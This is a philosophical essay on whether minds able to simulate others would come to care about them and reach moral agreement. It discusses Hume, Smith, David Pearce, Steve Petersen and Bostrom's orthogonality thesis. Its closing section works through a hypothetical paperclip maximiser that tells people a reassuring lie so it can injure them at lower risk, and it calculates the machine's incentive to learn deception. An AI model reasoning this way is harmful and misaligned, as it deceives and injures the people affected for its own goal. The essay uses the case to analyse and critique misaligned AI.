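# Would Simulating Other Minds Lead to Moral Agreement?

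## The proposal and the terms it depends on

Philosophers since at least the eighteenth century have tied morality to the ability to imagine what other people undergo. On a bold version of this idea, any mind able to simulate other minds and situations well enough would come to care about them, and all such minds would reach the same moral conclusions. Simulating here means representing another mind or a possible situation by working through it, whether by calculation or by imagining it from the inside. The claim belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral judgements are and how anyone could support them. It also depends on psychology, since how minds work partly determines whether understanding leads to caring.

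The proposal is attractive because much ordinary wrongdoing looks like a failure to grasp how it feels to the person wronged. People often apologize by saying "I had no idea", and a parent who asks a child how she would like it if someone did that to her expects the answer to change what the child does next. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, the philosopher David Pearce generalizes this idea. He argues that the human inability to fully take in another being's point of view is both a moral failing and "an intellectual failure to grasp an objective feature of the natural world". On this view, cruelty is a kind of ignorance and should shrink as knowledge grows, so a full-spectrum superintelligence, his term for a mind that grasps both the formal and the felt properties of all other minds, would be benevolent.

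Pearce has a sceptic raise the obvious objection that sociopaths know their victims suffer and don't care. Blackmailers could be another example, since they have to understand their victims quite well.

### Four steps

The proposal runs together four claims, and a person can accept any of them while rejecting the next:

1. Representation. A mind with enough skill at simulation represents accurately what others undergo.
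2. Motivation. Understanding another's state gives the one who understands it a matching reason or desire to act, so that whoever grasps how badly you want a pain to end comes to want it to end too.
3. Agreement. All who understand and are moved would reach the same moral conclusions.
4. Action. Those who reach these conclusions act on them.

Suppose Ruth owns a small building with her brother Martin. Their tenant Daniel is four months behind on rent because the warehouse where he works has cut his shifts, and Ruth has to decide whether to evict him. If she thinks he is spending the money on a car, her decision does not test the proposal, because she does not yet know his situation.

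Suppose she does know, in detail. She can foresee the evening when he opens the notice, what he will tell his daughter, and how many weeks he will sleep badly. She uses all of this to serve the notice when he is least likely to contest it. Her representation of Daniel is accurate, but the motivation is missing.

Suppose the thought of that evening troubles Ruth and Martin equally. Ruth concludes that Daniel should stay until the school year ends, because he has the most to lose. Martin concludes that Daniel should go, because the rent pays for their mother's carer and he thinks they owe more to her than to a tenant. Both understand Daniel and their mother correctly, and both are moved by each claim. The motivation step therefore holds, but the agreement step fails because they rank the claims differently.

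Suppose instead that Martin changes his mind and agrees with Ruth that Daniel should stay. Ruth promises to ring the letting agent and withdraw the notice. But the mortgage payment is due that week and the call will be awkward, so she puts it off and the notice takes effect. Philosophers call this weakness of will. The failure is only in her action, since she and Martin agree on what she should do.

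### What it means to simulate someone

The Ruth who times her notice so well has a predictive model of Daniel, which is a representation good enough to forecast what he will feel, say and do, whether or not she feels anything herself. A first-person representation is one that has, or shares, the felt character of the experience it represents. For example, a doctor who has never had a kidney stone can use a predictive model to tell a patient where the pain will go next and how long it will last. If the doctor has had one, she may also have a first-person representation of the pain and wince as she describes it.

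In *Of the love of fame*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume described how one person catches a feeling from another, a process he called sympathy. Outward signs in the other person's face and conversation give the observer an idea of the passion, which the observer at first conceives as belonging to someone else, like any other matter of fact. The idea then gains force and vivacity until it becomes the passion itself. Since Hume also held that ideas and impressions differ only in their force and vivacity, a predictive model and a first-person representation would lie on a single scale for him, and sympathy would move the observer from the first to the second. Pearce distinguishes more sharply between the capacity to represent a mind's formal properties and the capacity to represent its subjective ones. He thinks that a conventional digital computer could have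 the formal capacity while having no insight at all into what suffering is.

Hume's account creates a difficulty for the proposal. He thought that some relation to the other person, such as resemblance, nearness, kinship or acquaintance, enlivens our idea of what they feel, and that the sentiments of people far removed from us have little influence on us. So if one of two observers is Daniel's cousin, the cousin may feel Daniel's misery much more strongly than the other does, even though their ideas of it are equally accurate.

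Adam Smith explained sympathy differently from his friend Hume. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith asks the reader to picture a brother on the rack. The senses cannot convey what the brother feels, so the onlooker imagines being in his place, and the imagination copies the onlooker's own sensations, not the brother's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith's Moral and Political Philosophy* contrasts Hume's "contagion" account, in which we feel what the other person actually feels, with Smith's "projective" account, in which we feel what we would feel in the other person's circumstances.

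This is the difference between simulating a mind and simulating a scenario, and Smith's own examples show how far the two can diverge. A man who has lost his reason laughs and sings, and the onlooker grieves for him. A mother adds to her sick infant's present discomfort her own terror of what may follow, which the infant does not have. People pity the dead for the cold and the loneliness of the grave. In each case the spectator imagines the situation vividly and gets the feelings of the person in it wrong, or finds feelings where there are none. The error can run in the other direction too. Ruth might imagine losing a flat, remember that she has savings and a sister with a spare room, and conclude that eviction means an unpleasant fortnight. Daniel has no savings and no sister. (Smith also writes, in the passage about the rack, of becoming "in some measure the same person" as the sufferer,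 which comes closer to simulating the mind.)

Psychologists use the term perspective-taking for deliberately trying to imagine a situation from another person's point of view. It can take either form, so when people are told to put themselves in someone's shoes, it is unclear which of the two they will do.

### Whether understanding can move anyone

The motivation step raises an old dispute about what moves people to act. Hume argues in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that reason discovers how things are connected, for instance that one event will cause another, but that learning of the connection will not move a person who is indifferent to both events. In his notorious example, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. The modern Humean theory of motivation is that belief never produces action without a desire or something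 like one. Anti-Humeans reply that some beliefs can move a person directly or can produce the desire that does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes the Humean view as perhaps still dominant.

Humeans point out that two people may both believe they have a duty to give to famine relief, yet only one of them gives. Anti-Humeans reply that the other person must differ in some further belief or have a stronger competing motive. Humeans also argue from direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, so contrary facts count against it, whereas a desire is for the world to match it and can survive any number of contrary facts. A single state that was both belief and desire would then seem incoherent. Anti-Humeans reply that it can be coherent if the two directions of fit concern different propositions. The virtuous person believes that a state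 of affairs ought to come about, and desires that it come about.

*Belief and Motivation* (2013) defends the anti-Humean view by arguing that rationality requires a person to be motivated to do what she believes she has most reason to do, and that this belief can itself motivate her. Even if this is right, it is of limited help to the proposal, because the belief in question is already about reasons. Ruth's belief that Daniel will sleep badly is an ordinary empirical one, like the belief that an antibiotic will cure an infection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses as an example of a belief with no motivating force of its own. To argue on anti-Humean grounds that understanding leads to caring, one must also show that fully grasping suffering brings with it the belief that one has reason to relieve it.

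A Humean need not reject the motivation step. Pain seems to include wanting the pain to stop. If a first-person representation of pain also includes that want, the simulator acquires a desire along with the knowledge, which meets Hume's requirement. His account of sympathy describes how this happens in people. It remains unclear, however, what the simulator would want. Ruth, feeling something of Daniel's dread, may want Daniel to be all right. Psychologists would call that empathic concern, which means being motivated by another's welfare, as distinct from knowing how the other feels. She may equally want her own discomfort to end, in which case she can hand the file to an agent and stop taking his calls.

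The everyday evidence does not show which of these views is right. People who say "I had no idea" mostly cared all along about not hurting anyone, and the new knowledge directed that concern, as a Humean would expect.

Among anti-Humeans, virtue theorists such as John McDowell come closest to the proposal. They hold that only a complete conception of a situation, set within a wider understanding of how to live, is bound to motivate, so a person who remains unmoved has failed to see something. This position risks circularity. If being unmoved proves that someone has not fully understood, no case could count against the motivation step. Testing whether understanding moves people requires a way to tell whether they understand that does not depend on how they act.

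The same dispute underlies the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the thesis for artificial minds in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to ends. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence whose only goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible.

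Hume's theory supports the thesis, but Bostrom does not rest it on Hume. He argues that even if there were moral facts that motivated everyone who fully understood them, a mind might be excellent at planning and still lack the faculty needed to understand them that way. Pearce can accept this, since he concedes that an insentient machine might be powerful and indifferent. But Bostrom also allows for a mind that is motivated by its beliefs but has stronger standing desires. This conflicts with Pearce's view that a mind which felt every pain as its own could not go on wantonly inflicting pain.

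That is also a claim about the action step, and a demanding one. On the philosopher J. L. Mackie's reading, Plato held an earlier version of it, in which the rulers of his ideal city need only know the Good for that knowledge to override every contrary inclination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that contemporary philosophers apparently all reject this view. Even those who think that moral judgement always motivates accept that depression, weakness of will or a stronger desire can defeat the motive.

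### What would count as agreement

Moral convergence happens when different minds reach the same moral conclusions from different starting points. The condition about starting points distinguishes convergence from agreement that spreads by contagion. Hume, for example, thought people of one nation have similar temperaments and ways of thinking because sympathy spreads opinions from neighbour to neighbour. Another nation could come to agree on something else in the same way.

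People may also converge in their beliefs, motives or actions without converging in all three. Two landlords who both let a tenant stay, one out of pity and the other because an empty flat would cost her more, converge only in action. Ruth and Martin, in the version where they quarrel, share their motives but differ in belief about what to do. Philosophers disagree about whether two people could share a moral belief while only one of them had any motive to act on it. The test case is the amoralist, who apparently makes moral judgements but is not moved by them. Some philosophers think that such a person cannot be judging sincerely, or has not mastered the moral concepts, while others think that we often observe people like this.

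Moral realism is, roughly, the view that moral judgements can be true or false and that some are true. More robust forms add that their truth does not depend on anyone's opinion. Realism would naturally explain the agreement step, since minds that investigate the same facts may be expected to reach the same answers, but realism does not entail agreement, nor agreement realism. A realist can think that some minds cannot detect moral facts, or detect them and remain unmoved, and an anti-realist can expect agreement among minds whose makeup is similar enough.

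Smith gave the best-known early method for deriving a common standard from sympathy. He wrote that when we judge our own conduct, we divide ourselves into two persons, a judge and a person judged, and try to see what we have done as a fair and impartial spectator would. If we can enter into our own motives from that position, we approve of them. The standard is the reaction of a well-informed spectator with no stake in the matter, which may differ from the reactions of our actual neighbours. AdamSmithWorks' *The Psychological and Normative Framework of TMS* (2020) therefore classes Smith's account as a modest ideal observer theory, which appeals to how a judge would respond under conditions that make the response reliable.

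The impartial spectator rules out partiality towards oneself as a source of disagreement, but it is less clear that it rules out the other sources. Smith thought that a person who grew up alone would have no notion of the propriety of his own conduct, because other people are the mirror in which anyone first sees it. Everybody's spectator therefore begins as a product of a particular society, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it can later become a standpoint from which to criticise that society. Smith accepted that custom would have some effect, and that the Dutch valued frugality more than the Poles did, and the French valued politeness more than the Russians did. He regarded these as differences of emphasis and thought that no society could differ in the essentials and survive. But Ruth and Martin also differ only in emphasis, over which of two real claims should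 weigh more, and whether Daniel keeps his flat depends on that difference.

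## David Pearce: a mind that fully understood suffering would not cause it

Pearce would say that Ruth and Martin differ only because neither knows enough. If each felt Daniel's dread and their mother's dread exactly as Daniel and their mother do, they would only have to notice which was worse. *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) presents this idea as part of a forecast that human beings will rewrite their own genes, abolish suffering throughout the living world and become full-spectrum superintelligences themselves. Pearce also defended the idea in long exchanges on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and artificial intelligence. HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014) collects his side of those exchanges.

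### The argument

The argument has roughly six steps:

1. A mind is intelligent to the extent that it represents the world adequately.
2. Experiences are part of the world.
3. To represent agony adequately, a mind must have a state that shares the agony's awfulness.
4. So a mind that is indifferent to someone's agony has not adequately represented it.
5. The sense that one's own experiences matter more than anyone else's is an illusion, which a better mind would lose.
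6. So a mind that fully understood all other minds would weigh their experiences impartially and act accordingly.

In the first two steps, Pearce argues that ignorance of experience is a failure of intelligence. He imagines a tribe of people blind from birth, all excellent reasoners, one of whom takes a drug that gives him visual experiences. The man cannot convince the others that these experiences matter, and better logic would not help them, because they have never had such experiences. Pearce thinks humans are similarly ignorant of what bats experience when they navigate by echo, and to a lesser degree of what other humans experience. If experiences are physical events, as he provisionally assumes, they are as much a part of nature as the mass of the electron, so a mind that could not find out about them would be missing something basic about nature.

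The third step is unusual because representing a thing does not usually mean sharing its properties. A person can know that coal is black without any part of her turning black. Pearce thinks agony is different because its awfulness is part of what it is, so a representation that leaves out the awfulness leaves out the agony. He doubts that the sentence "I'm in agony; but the agony doesn't matter" makes sense. You pull your hand out of a fire without first asking how an "ought" could follow from an "is", because the feeling already includes the sense that you ought not to be in this state. He suggests that a full-spectrum superintelligence would similarly act to end all the suffering it could reach.

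Pearce does not think other values have this standing. In one of the HedWeb comments, he imagines scientists using electrodes and conditioning to make a man find paperclips supremely valuable. If they then give the man drugs that block dopamine and opioids, he sees the paperclips as bits of wire again. In Pearce's view, a man who understood his own brain would see that the paperclips' value had come from his pleasure, whereas agony is bad even when it isn't about anything. His best guess is that pleasure and pain are the only measure of value in nature. But people can keep a value after learning where it comes from. A mother who learns that her love for her son depends on hormones usually goes on loving him.

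Pearce's low opinion of digital computers rests partly on his suspicion that conscious minds depend on quantum effects in the brain, which he admits is not a mainstream view. The argument above does not depend on this suspicion, which concerns which machines could become full-spectrum minds, not how such a mind would behave.

### Jane, Jill and the sadist

A LessWrong guide to decision theory used a woman called Jane, who picks a hamburger, as its example of a rational chooser. In the HedWeb comments, Pearce objects that Jane is irrational because she discounts the cow's much stronger preference not to have its throat slit, even though a hamburger gives her only slightly more pleasure than a veggie burger would. She acts on her own weaker preference because only that one is vivid to her. Pearce contrasts her with Jill, who counts the preferences of other creatures along with her own.

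Pearce then imagines the two women in a slaveholding society. Both want a comfortable life, and neither believes in objective moral facts. Both know that their slaves want freedom more than they themselves want comfort, though neither can feel the slaves' preference first-hand. Jill frees her slaves, but Jane keeps hers, reasoning that they have no means of getting what they want. Pearce asks whether Jane's policy is ideal rationality or realpolitik.

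In another case, Jill considers spending her savings. She cannot feel her future self's wish not to be destitute in old age, yet most people would think it irrational for her to ignore it. Pearce argues that ignoring the slaves is the same mistake, because in both cases someone assumes that a wish doesn't matter because they cannot feel it.

The slaveholders are an awkward example for someone who thinks cruelty is ignorance. Jane and Jill know the same things about their slaves, and neither can feel what the slaves feel. They differ because Jill follows the rule that the stronger preference should win, whoever has it, and Jane does not. Jill reaches the right answer without any first-person representation of slavery, so the example supports a principle of impartiality, and simulation plays no part in it.

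The sadist is a harder case, since he understands that his victim is suffering and enjoys it. Pearce replies that the sadist's brain releases opioids as he watches, which add to his representation of the victim a pleasure that the victim does not feel. To the extent that he finds panic enjoyable, he misrepresents it. Pearce says the same of a masochist who is aroused by a video of someone in real, unwanted pain. He also mentions experiments in which electrodes make people find everything funny, and supposes that someone in this condition might laugh while her own child drowned, even though nothing about the drowning would be funny.

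This fits the masochist fairly well. He may imagine the victim as thrilled because he would be thrilled, the same error Smith's spectators make when they pity the dead for the cold of the grave. Pearce's account fits the sadist less well. Suppose Martin enjoys watching a business rival lose a lawsuit. He knows that losing feels bad, and he enjoys the fact that his rival is miserable. If he found out that the rival was secretly relieved, his pleasure would disappear, so he has to understand the rival's feelings correctly to enjoy them. Pearce can still say that if Martin felt the misery at full strength, it would overwhelm the pleasure. That may be true, but it is a prediction about which feeling would be stronger, and the pleasure could be stronger without Martin being mistaken about anything.

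### Knowing a pain and having it

A woman who gave birth ten years ago knows what labour is like, and she can describe it without being in pain. She seems to have first-person knowledge with little of the disturbance that Pearce considers inseparable from it. He would answer that memories vary in how faithfully they reproduce an experience, and that hers is a faint copy, while a perfect one would hurt.

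A mind that perfectly copied the suffering of others might be unable to help anyone. Pearce observes that people in blind panic cannot reflect on their own state, and he says in the chapter that uniform despair is incompatible with intelligent agency. A mind that perfectly represented a panicking cow would be panicking too, and one that did so for every cow in every slaughterhouse would be unable to weigh anything. To help the cows, it would have to confine the panic to one part of itself while another part observed and made plans. But then it is unclear why the observing part should care. If Pearce says that a unified mind has no such detached part, then panic would again leave the mind unable to help.

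Even a mind that feels a stranger's burns as its own could end its pain by cutting the connection instead of putting out the fire, just as Ruth could hand Daniel's file to an agent. Pearce could rightly reply that such a mind would no longer be full-spectrum, but a mind in agony might gladly accept that to stop the pain.

G Gordon Worley III, commenting on a web excerpt of Pearce's chapter, questions whether a superintelligence would feel the pain of the minds it models. He thinks the argument assumes that it would model other minds as humans do, with the same machinery it uses to model itself. If it used separate machinery, it might predict what others feel without any empathy. Someone replying to him grants that an unfeeling machine could take over the world, and claims only that it would not count as a full-spectrum superintelligence.

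### Losing the illusion of being the centre

Pearce uses the term "egocentric illusion" for the sense that the world centres on oneself, and says that he seems to be at the centre of the universe wherever he goes. Natural selection favoured the illusion, since an animal that gave a stranger's hunger the same weight as its own would have left fewer descendants. It also explains why a person might sacrifice a small, faraway country to save her own child. Pearce thinks psychopaths have the illusion to a high degree, but nearly everybody has it to some degree. He compares building it into a theory of rationality to building an earth-centred cosmos into physics.

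Jane would be wrong to believe that she is literally the centre of the universe, but she doesn't need that belief to eat the burger. She can agree that she is one creature among billions and that a complete description of the universe would give her lunch no special place. She can still want lunch, because her preference is not a claim about where the centre is.

A view without a centre also does not imply that anyone should care about the creatures in it. Someone who regarded all suffering, including his own, as equally unimportant would still be impartial. To exclude him, Pearce has to return to his third step: agony matters by its very nature, and no one's agony is privileged, so all agony matters.

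I find the pronouns are where this argument is most vulnerable.

Pearce describes the feeling of a hand in the fire as the feeling that *I* ought not to be in this state. His argument depends on the broader claim that nobody ought to be in such a state. In the comments he says that agony is "subjectively disvaluable", meaning bad for the one who has it. Jane can accept that about every cow and still ask why it gives her a reason not to eat a burger.

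Pearce's remarks on oxytocin, a hormone involved in trust and bonding, suggest that fellow feeling does not produce impartiality either. He warns that more oxytocin could make people less friendly to outsiders by binding them more closely to their own group. He concludes that the world needs empathy and systematic reasoning, both highly developed, which implies that empathy does not supply the reasoning.

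### Whether the claim is true by definition

Pearce's definitions come close to giving him the "empty definitional victory" that he says in the comments he is not after. His six provisional criteria for full-spectrum superintelligence include a faculty for taking other perspectives and a way of telling the important from the trivial, although he admits that what matters is hugely contentious. Later in the chapter, he suggests spreading extremely valuable experiences across the cosmos as a possible criterion. If a mind must spread bliss to qualify as a full-spectrum superintelligence, then such minds are benevolent by definition.

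Pearce treats the word "understand" in a similar way. He writes that anyone who is not profoundly disturbed by torture has not understood it. Even if we accept this usage, the sceptic can describe a mind that predicts and plans superbly but lacks understanding in Pearce's sense. Pearce agrees that such a mind might turn humans into paperclips. He even grants that the orthogonality thesis is most likely true if superintelligent paperclip maximisers are feasible. He hopes for convergence only among minds that feel pleasure and pain.

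Part of Pearce's claim could be tested. He expects brain-scanning technology to let one person share another's experience, which he calls naturalised telepathy. Suppose researchers connected Jane to the cow and confirmed from her brain activity that she was feeling what the cow felt. Pearce predicts that she would put down the burger. Because the researchers could tell how well she understood the cow without looking at what she did next, the test would avoid the circularity that threatened McDowell's position. The nearest natural cases are people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel something on their own bodies when they watch another person being touched. Pearce asserts that such people cannot run slaughterhouses.

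Pearce usually says only that minds that fully understood suffering could not harm others *wantonly*. This makes the claim more plausible and much narrower, because most people who harm others do it to get something else, such as rent in Ruth's case or lunch in Jane's. To show that full understanding would stop them, Pearce has to assume that they would compare what they gain with what others lose, and count both equally.

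### What such minds would agree on

Pearce doubts that perfectly rational minds could share every fact, including facts about how things feel, and still disagree. He compares such a disagreement to a fist fight between two mirror-touch synaesthetes. He gives these minds Jill's rule that stronger preferences outweigh weaker ones. Under this rule, the interests of a cow or a human outweigh those of a less sentient mosquito. He also accepts that if a shortage of paperclips caused a superintelligence superhuman anguish, that anguish would take precedence over human despair.

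Under this rule, Ruth and Martin would have nothing to argue about once they had measured everyone's distress. But Martin thinks he owes more to his mother because she is his mother. If he felt Daniel's dread at full strength, he would know how bad it is, but he could still think his mother comes first.

Agreement among such minds would not necessarily be good for people. Pearce says that benevolence towards all sentient beings no more implies friendliness to humans in particular than to Aryans. He finds it unclear why a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes" to keep existing in their present form. It might rebuild humans as blissful angels. Classical utilitarians, who want the most total happiness, seem committed to converting all the matter they can reach into utilitronium, a hypothetical substance organized to produce as much bliss as possible. This would end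 intelligent life. Pearce tentatively predicts a gentler future, in which intelligent beings live with varying degrees of bliss, but he finds the spread of utilitronium plausible in the long run.

Negative utilitarians think that our duties end once we have abolished suffering, while preference utilitarians want beings to get what they prefer. In the HedWeb comments, Pearce wonders whether both groups and classical utilitarians could accept a compromise. Nobody would create experiences below "hedonic zero", the point at which experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Existing beings would become happier by careful steps, and a vast expanse of blissful matter would surround the region where they live. Classical utilitarians would insist on the blissful matter, and most of the others would not mind it. Pearce calls the result "not ideal by anyone's lights" and asks whether even this is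 too rosy.

If knowing how everything feels settled what to do, these camps would eventually have nothing left to compromise about. Pearce could say that present-day utilitarians still lack this knowledge, but some of their disagreements do not seem to be about how anything feels. For example, they might disagree about whether it is worse for a trillion people to suffer one pinprick each or for one being to suffer immense torture. A mind could represent each of these experiences perfectly and still not know how to add up the pinpricks, because none of the trillion people feels the total. If the mind felt all the pinpricks at once, it would have an experience that none of them has. Pearce leaves open how even a classical utilitarian should trade quantity against intensity.

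### Understanding without matching action

Pearce concedes in the comments that a greater capacity for taking perspectives does not guarantee equivalent action, though he presumes that greater empathic concern makes such action more likely. For example, he notes that the growing consideration for animals documented by the psychologist Steven Pinker has not yet stopped factory farming from growing too. He expects meat grown from cells to change this, and his best guess is that humanity will recognize that animals suffer as we do shortly after cheap and tasty cultured meat reaches the supermarkets. If he is right, people will recognize this suffering after they stop wanting to eat animals, but his argument requires the recognition to come first.

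Pearce is also unsure how much empathy contributed to past moral progress. He knows of no evidence that vegans are more compassionate than vegetarians, and suspects that widening concern may reflect a growing dislike of inconsistency. He describes Bill Gates, who has paid for vast numbers of vaccinations, as unusually rational but not unusually empathetic. These remarks fit the example of Jill the slaveholder, who did the right thing by applying a rule to people whose feelings she could not share.

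More access to other minds might make things worse for a while. Pearce predicts that if today's humans could read each other's thoughts, most personal relationships would collapse in acrimony, because many of those thoughts are ill-natured. If Ruth could read Martin's mind, she would find his fear for their mother, but also everything he has ever thought about Ruth.

### Steve Petersen's route through goals

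The philosopher Steve Petersen reaches a similar conclusion without relying on shared feeling. His *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) replies to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), using mostly premises that he thinks Bostrom accepts. He first points out that a goal like "maximize paperclips" is too vague to program. It does not specify whether to count staples, clips too small to hold any paper, or clips in a world with no paper or people left. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

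Hume's view of motivation seems to make this impossible. If the machine corrects its goal by some standard, then meeting that standard was already its real goal. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine has not learned anything. Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence, meaning how well the machine's beliefs and possible goals fit together. Coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. He thinks people reason this way about their own ends. When Scrooge comes to value cheer over cash, for example, he seems to have changed his fundamental values for the better.

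Coherence alone does not make anyone ethical. Petersen cites Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximize suffering. He therefore adds a requirement of coherence over time, and illustrates it with the philosopher Sharon Street's character Hortense. Hortense does not care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she saves money on anaesthetic by booking painful surgery for a Tuesday. She knows she will be horrified on the day and try to cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. Petersen thinks she looks more like two agents in conflict than one agent with an odd preference.

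A program can copy itself, divide or rewrite its own personality, so it is hard to say which future agents are still the same agent. Bostrom suggests that we might instead identify these agents by "teleological threads", lines of agents that carry on the same goal. Petersen adds that the threads also extend into the past. The machine directs its successors towards its goal just as its human designers directed it towards theirs, so it should consult their intentions when it works out what its goal is. It would then discover that they wanted *useful* paperclips. If the designer was a mad scientist, the machine would notice that she too inherited her goals from others, and that no sharp line separates her goals from those of other humans. It would end up seeking coherence among the goals of all creatures, and Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

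This also answers an objection to Pearce's comparison between Jill's slaves and Jill's old age. Jill will enjoy her retirement savings herself, but nobody repays her for freeing her slaves. Henry Sidgwick, whom Petersen quotes, thought common sense treats the distinction between one individual and another as "real and fundamental". Petersen replies that the distinction blurs for minds that can duplicate themselves, so they would have less reason to treat their own future differently from anyone else's.

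Unlike Pearce's argument, Petersen's could apply to machines that feel nothing. But Petersen moves rather quickly from saying that lines are blurred to saying that there is no difference. Tokyo is not a village, even though there is no sharp line between villages and cities. A machine that wants to know what its designer meant by "paperclip" has good reason to study her intentions, and some reason to study the people who influenced her. That doesn't give it a reason to promote the goals of her rivals, or of the cow. Even if it did take everyone's goals into account, it would have to decide how much each should count when they conflict, and more than one answer can be coherent, just as Ruth and Martin each have a coherent view about Daniel.

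Petersen gives only about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, because his argument needs several plausible claims to all be true. He also allows that engineers might be able to specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, and that maximizing the number of such objects might be enough of a goal for a superintelligence. That machine would have nothing to learn about its goal, and Petersen says that in this case "we would still be in serious trouble".

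## The paperclip maximiser: modelling suffering without being moved by it

Petersen worried about a machine whose goal needed no interpreting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and has long warned about the dangers of artificial intelligence, had already described one to Pearce. They were arguing in the comments on *Decision Theory FAQ*, the guide in which Jane chose her hamburger. Pearce had just explained how a man with electrodes in his brain might come to adore paperclips. Yudkowsky replied that his paperclip maximiser doesn't adore anything. It works out which action will lead to the most paperclips and takes that action.

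### Where suffering enters the calculation

The machine needs a world model, a way of searching for plans, and a rule for choosing among them. The world model begins by treating simpler hypotheses as more probable and revises the probabilities as evidence comes in. For any plan, it predicts how likely each possible outcome is. The search finds plans worth considering, and the rule picks the one with the highest expected number of paperclips, which is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

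score of plan p = sum over all outcomes w of P(w | p) × C(w)

Here P(w | p) is the probability of outcome w if the machine carries out plan p, and C(w) is the number of paperclips in that outcome.

Everything the machine knows about suffering goes into P. People in pain may flee, sue or sabotage factories, and a machine that didn't know this would make bad predictions about its output. C counts only paperclips, so it gives the same value to two futures with the same number of paperclips, even if a million people are in agony in one of them. Learning more about agony improves P without changing C.

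Yudkowsky adds that the machine uses the same rule to decide whether to modify itself. If it could rewrite its code so that it cared about people's pain, it would estimate how many paperclips the rewritten machine would make.

Decision theorists use "utility" to mean a number that represents what an agent prefers, and crazy88, who wrote the guide with a collaborator, distinguishes it from happiness. An agent need not feel anything when its utility goes up, so the machine could have many paperclips and a high C without being happy.

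One comment in the *Decision Theory FAQ* thread breaks the machine's abilities into three "purely epistemic feats": predicting how many paperclips each action would lead to, finding plans that would lead to unusually many if followed, and working out which possible minds would be good at these tasks. A person who hated paperclips could do all three, since they only require answering questions of fact. But once a machine can answer these questions, an engineer can make it act on the answers. Anyone who thinks a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is impossible has to say which of the questions a superintelligence could not answer.

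Pearce would have to say that a machine cannot predict what people will do unless it feels what they feel.

### A worked example

Suppose a paperclip maximiser is choosing between two plans. Plan A produces 1,000,000 paperclips and injures a thousand people. Plan B produces 900,000 and injures nobody. If the machine has no model of how people respond to injury, it chooses A.

The machine then studies the people more closely. It predicts that they will be frightened and angry, with a 20 per cent chance of destroying its entire output. A is now worth 0.8 × 1,000,000 = 800,000 paperclips, so the machine chooses B. After studying them further, it finds a reassuring lie that would reduce the risk to 5 per cent. A is now worth 950,000 paperclips, so the machine switches back to A.

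| What the machine predicts | Expected clips from A | Expected clips from B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resistance | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | A |
| 20% risk of losing everything under A | 800,000 | 900,000 | B |
| Deceit reduces the risk to 5% | 950,000 | 900,000 | A |

The machine never attached any value to people's injuries. It spares people whenever the risk of losing its output is above 10 per cent, because A's expected output then falls below 900,000, and otherwise it injures them. Someone who watched only the first change would see the machine learn how much its plan would hurt people and then decide not to hurt them, and might naturally but wrongly conclude that understanding had made it kinder.

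The machine also has a strong incentive to understand people. Before learning about them, it would have chosen A and ended up with 800,000 paperclips on average. Learning that people fight back raises this to 900,000, and learning how to deceive them raises it to 950,000. It should therefore be willing to use nearly 150,000 paperclips' worth of resources to learn about people.

A machine with some concern for people would have an extra term in its calculation, such as a deduction of 200 paperclips for each person it injures. This takes 200,000 paperclips off A's total, so the machine chooses B even if it has found a perfect lie and runs no risk. The two machines behave identically when the risk is 20 per cent. Telling them apart requires seeing what they do when they can hurt people without risk to themselves.

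### Would understanding paperclips make us love them?

Pearce said that anyone who is not profoundly disturbed by torture has not understood it. Another commenter replied that, similarly, anyone who doesn't want to maximise paperclips has not understood "the ineffable appeal of paperclipping". If fully understanding a mind means being moved by whatever moves it, fully understanding a paperclip maximiser would make us want to make paperclips. Most people think they could understand such a mind without coming to share that desire.

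Yudkowsky makes the same point in a comment. He says he can model minds that have paperclipping machinery, though he has none in his own head. By the same reasoning, a maximiser without pleasure or pain could model Pearce and work out how badly he wants to be happy, and even why he writes papers about how hard happiness is to describe. If we stipulate that the machine doesn't "know" happiness unless happiness moves it, then Pearce doesn't know what it is like to be a conscious paperclip maximiser either.

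In his replies, collected on HedWeb, Pearce first denies that the two cases are alike. We have good evidence that pain and pleasure exist, but none for "clippiness", his name for a separate dimension of experience in which paperclips feel valuable for their own sake. He doubts that anything could matter to a mind without pleasure or pain. If he is right, we have missed nothing by not loving paperclips. A superintelligent maximiser should also understand why a shortage of clippiness doesn't trouble humans.

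This may answer the commenter, but it doesn't help much against Yudkowsky's machine, which has no feelings about paperclips. Its rule picks the plan with the most paperclips even if nothing matters to it in Pearce's sense.

Pearce also considers what would follow if clippiness were real. Humans would then be ignorant of part of the world, and could fix this by adding a module to their brains, as they might to find out what it is like to be a bat. The upgraded human would feel the goodness of both bliss and clippiness. Pearce asks how she would choose between them, and admits that he is "floundering".

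I think Pearce concedes more here than he seems to notice. Two upgraded humans could both feel everything there is to feel about bliss and clippiness. Each would still have to decide how much bliss a given amount of clippiness is worth, and they could decide differently. So even if understanding always brought motivation, they might not agree about what to do. Pearce avoids this problem only if nothing but pleasure and pain feels valuable in itself, which is his best guess.

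Yudkowsky also tries to explain why Pearce's view is so appealing. Happiness seems to have a quality of being worth pursuing, and anyone who noticed this quality would apparently have to pursue happiness. Yudkowsky thinks this quality is the mind's representation of its own motivation. When Pearce imagines a machine that truly understands happiness, he uses his own brain, so the imagined machine wants happiness too. When he removes the wanting, the machine seems to him to have lost some knowledge. Yudkowsky says he held roughly Pearce's view around 1996 and abandoned it in 2003.

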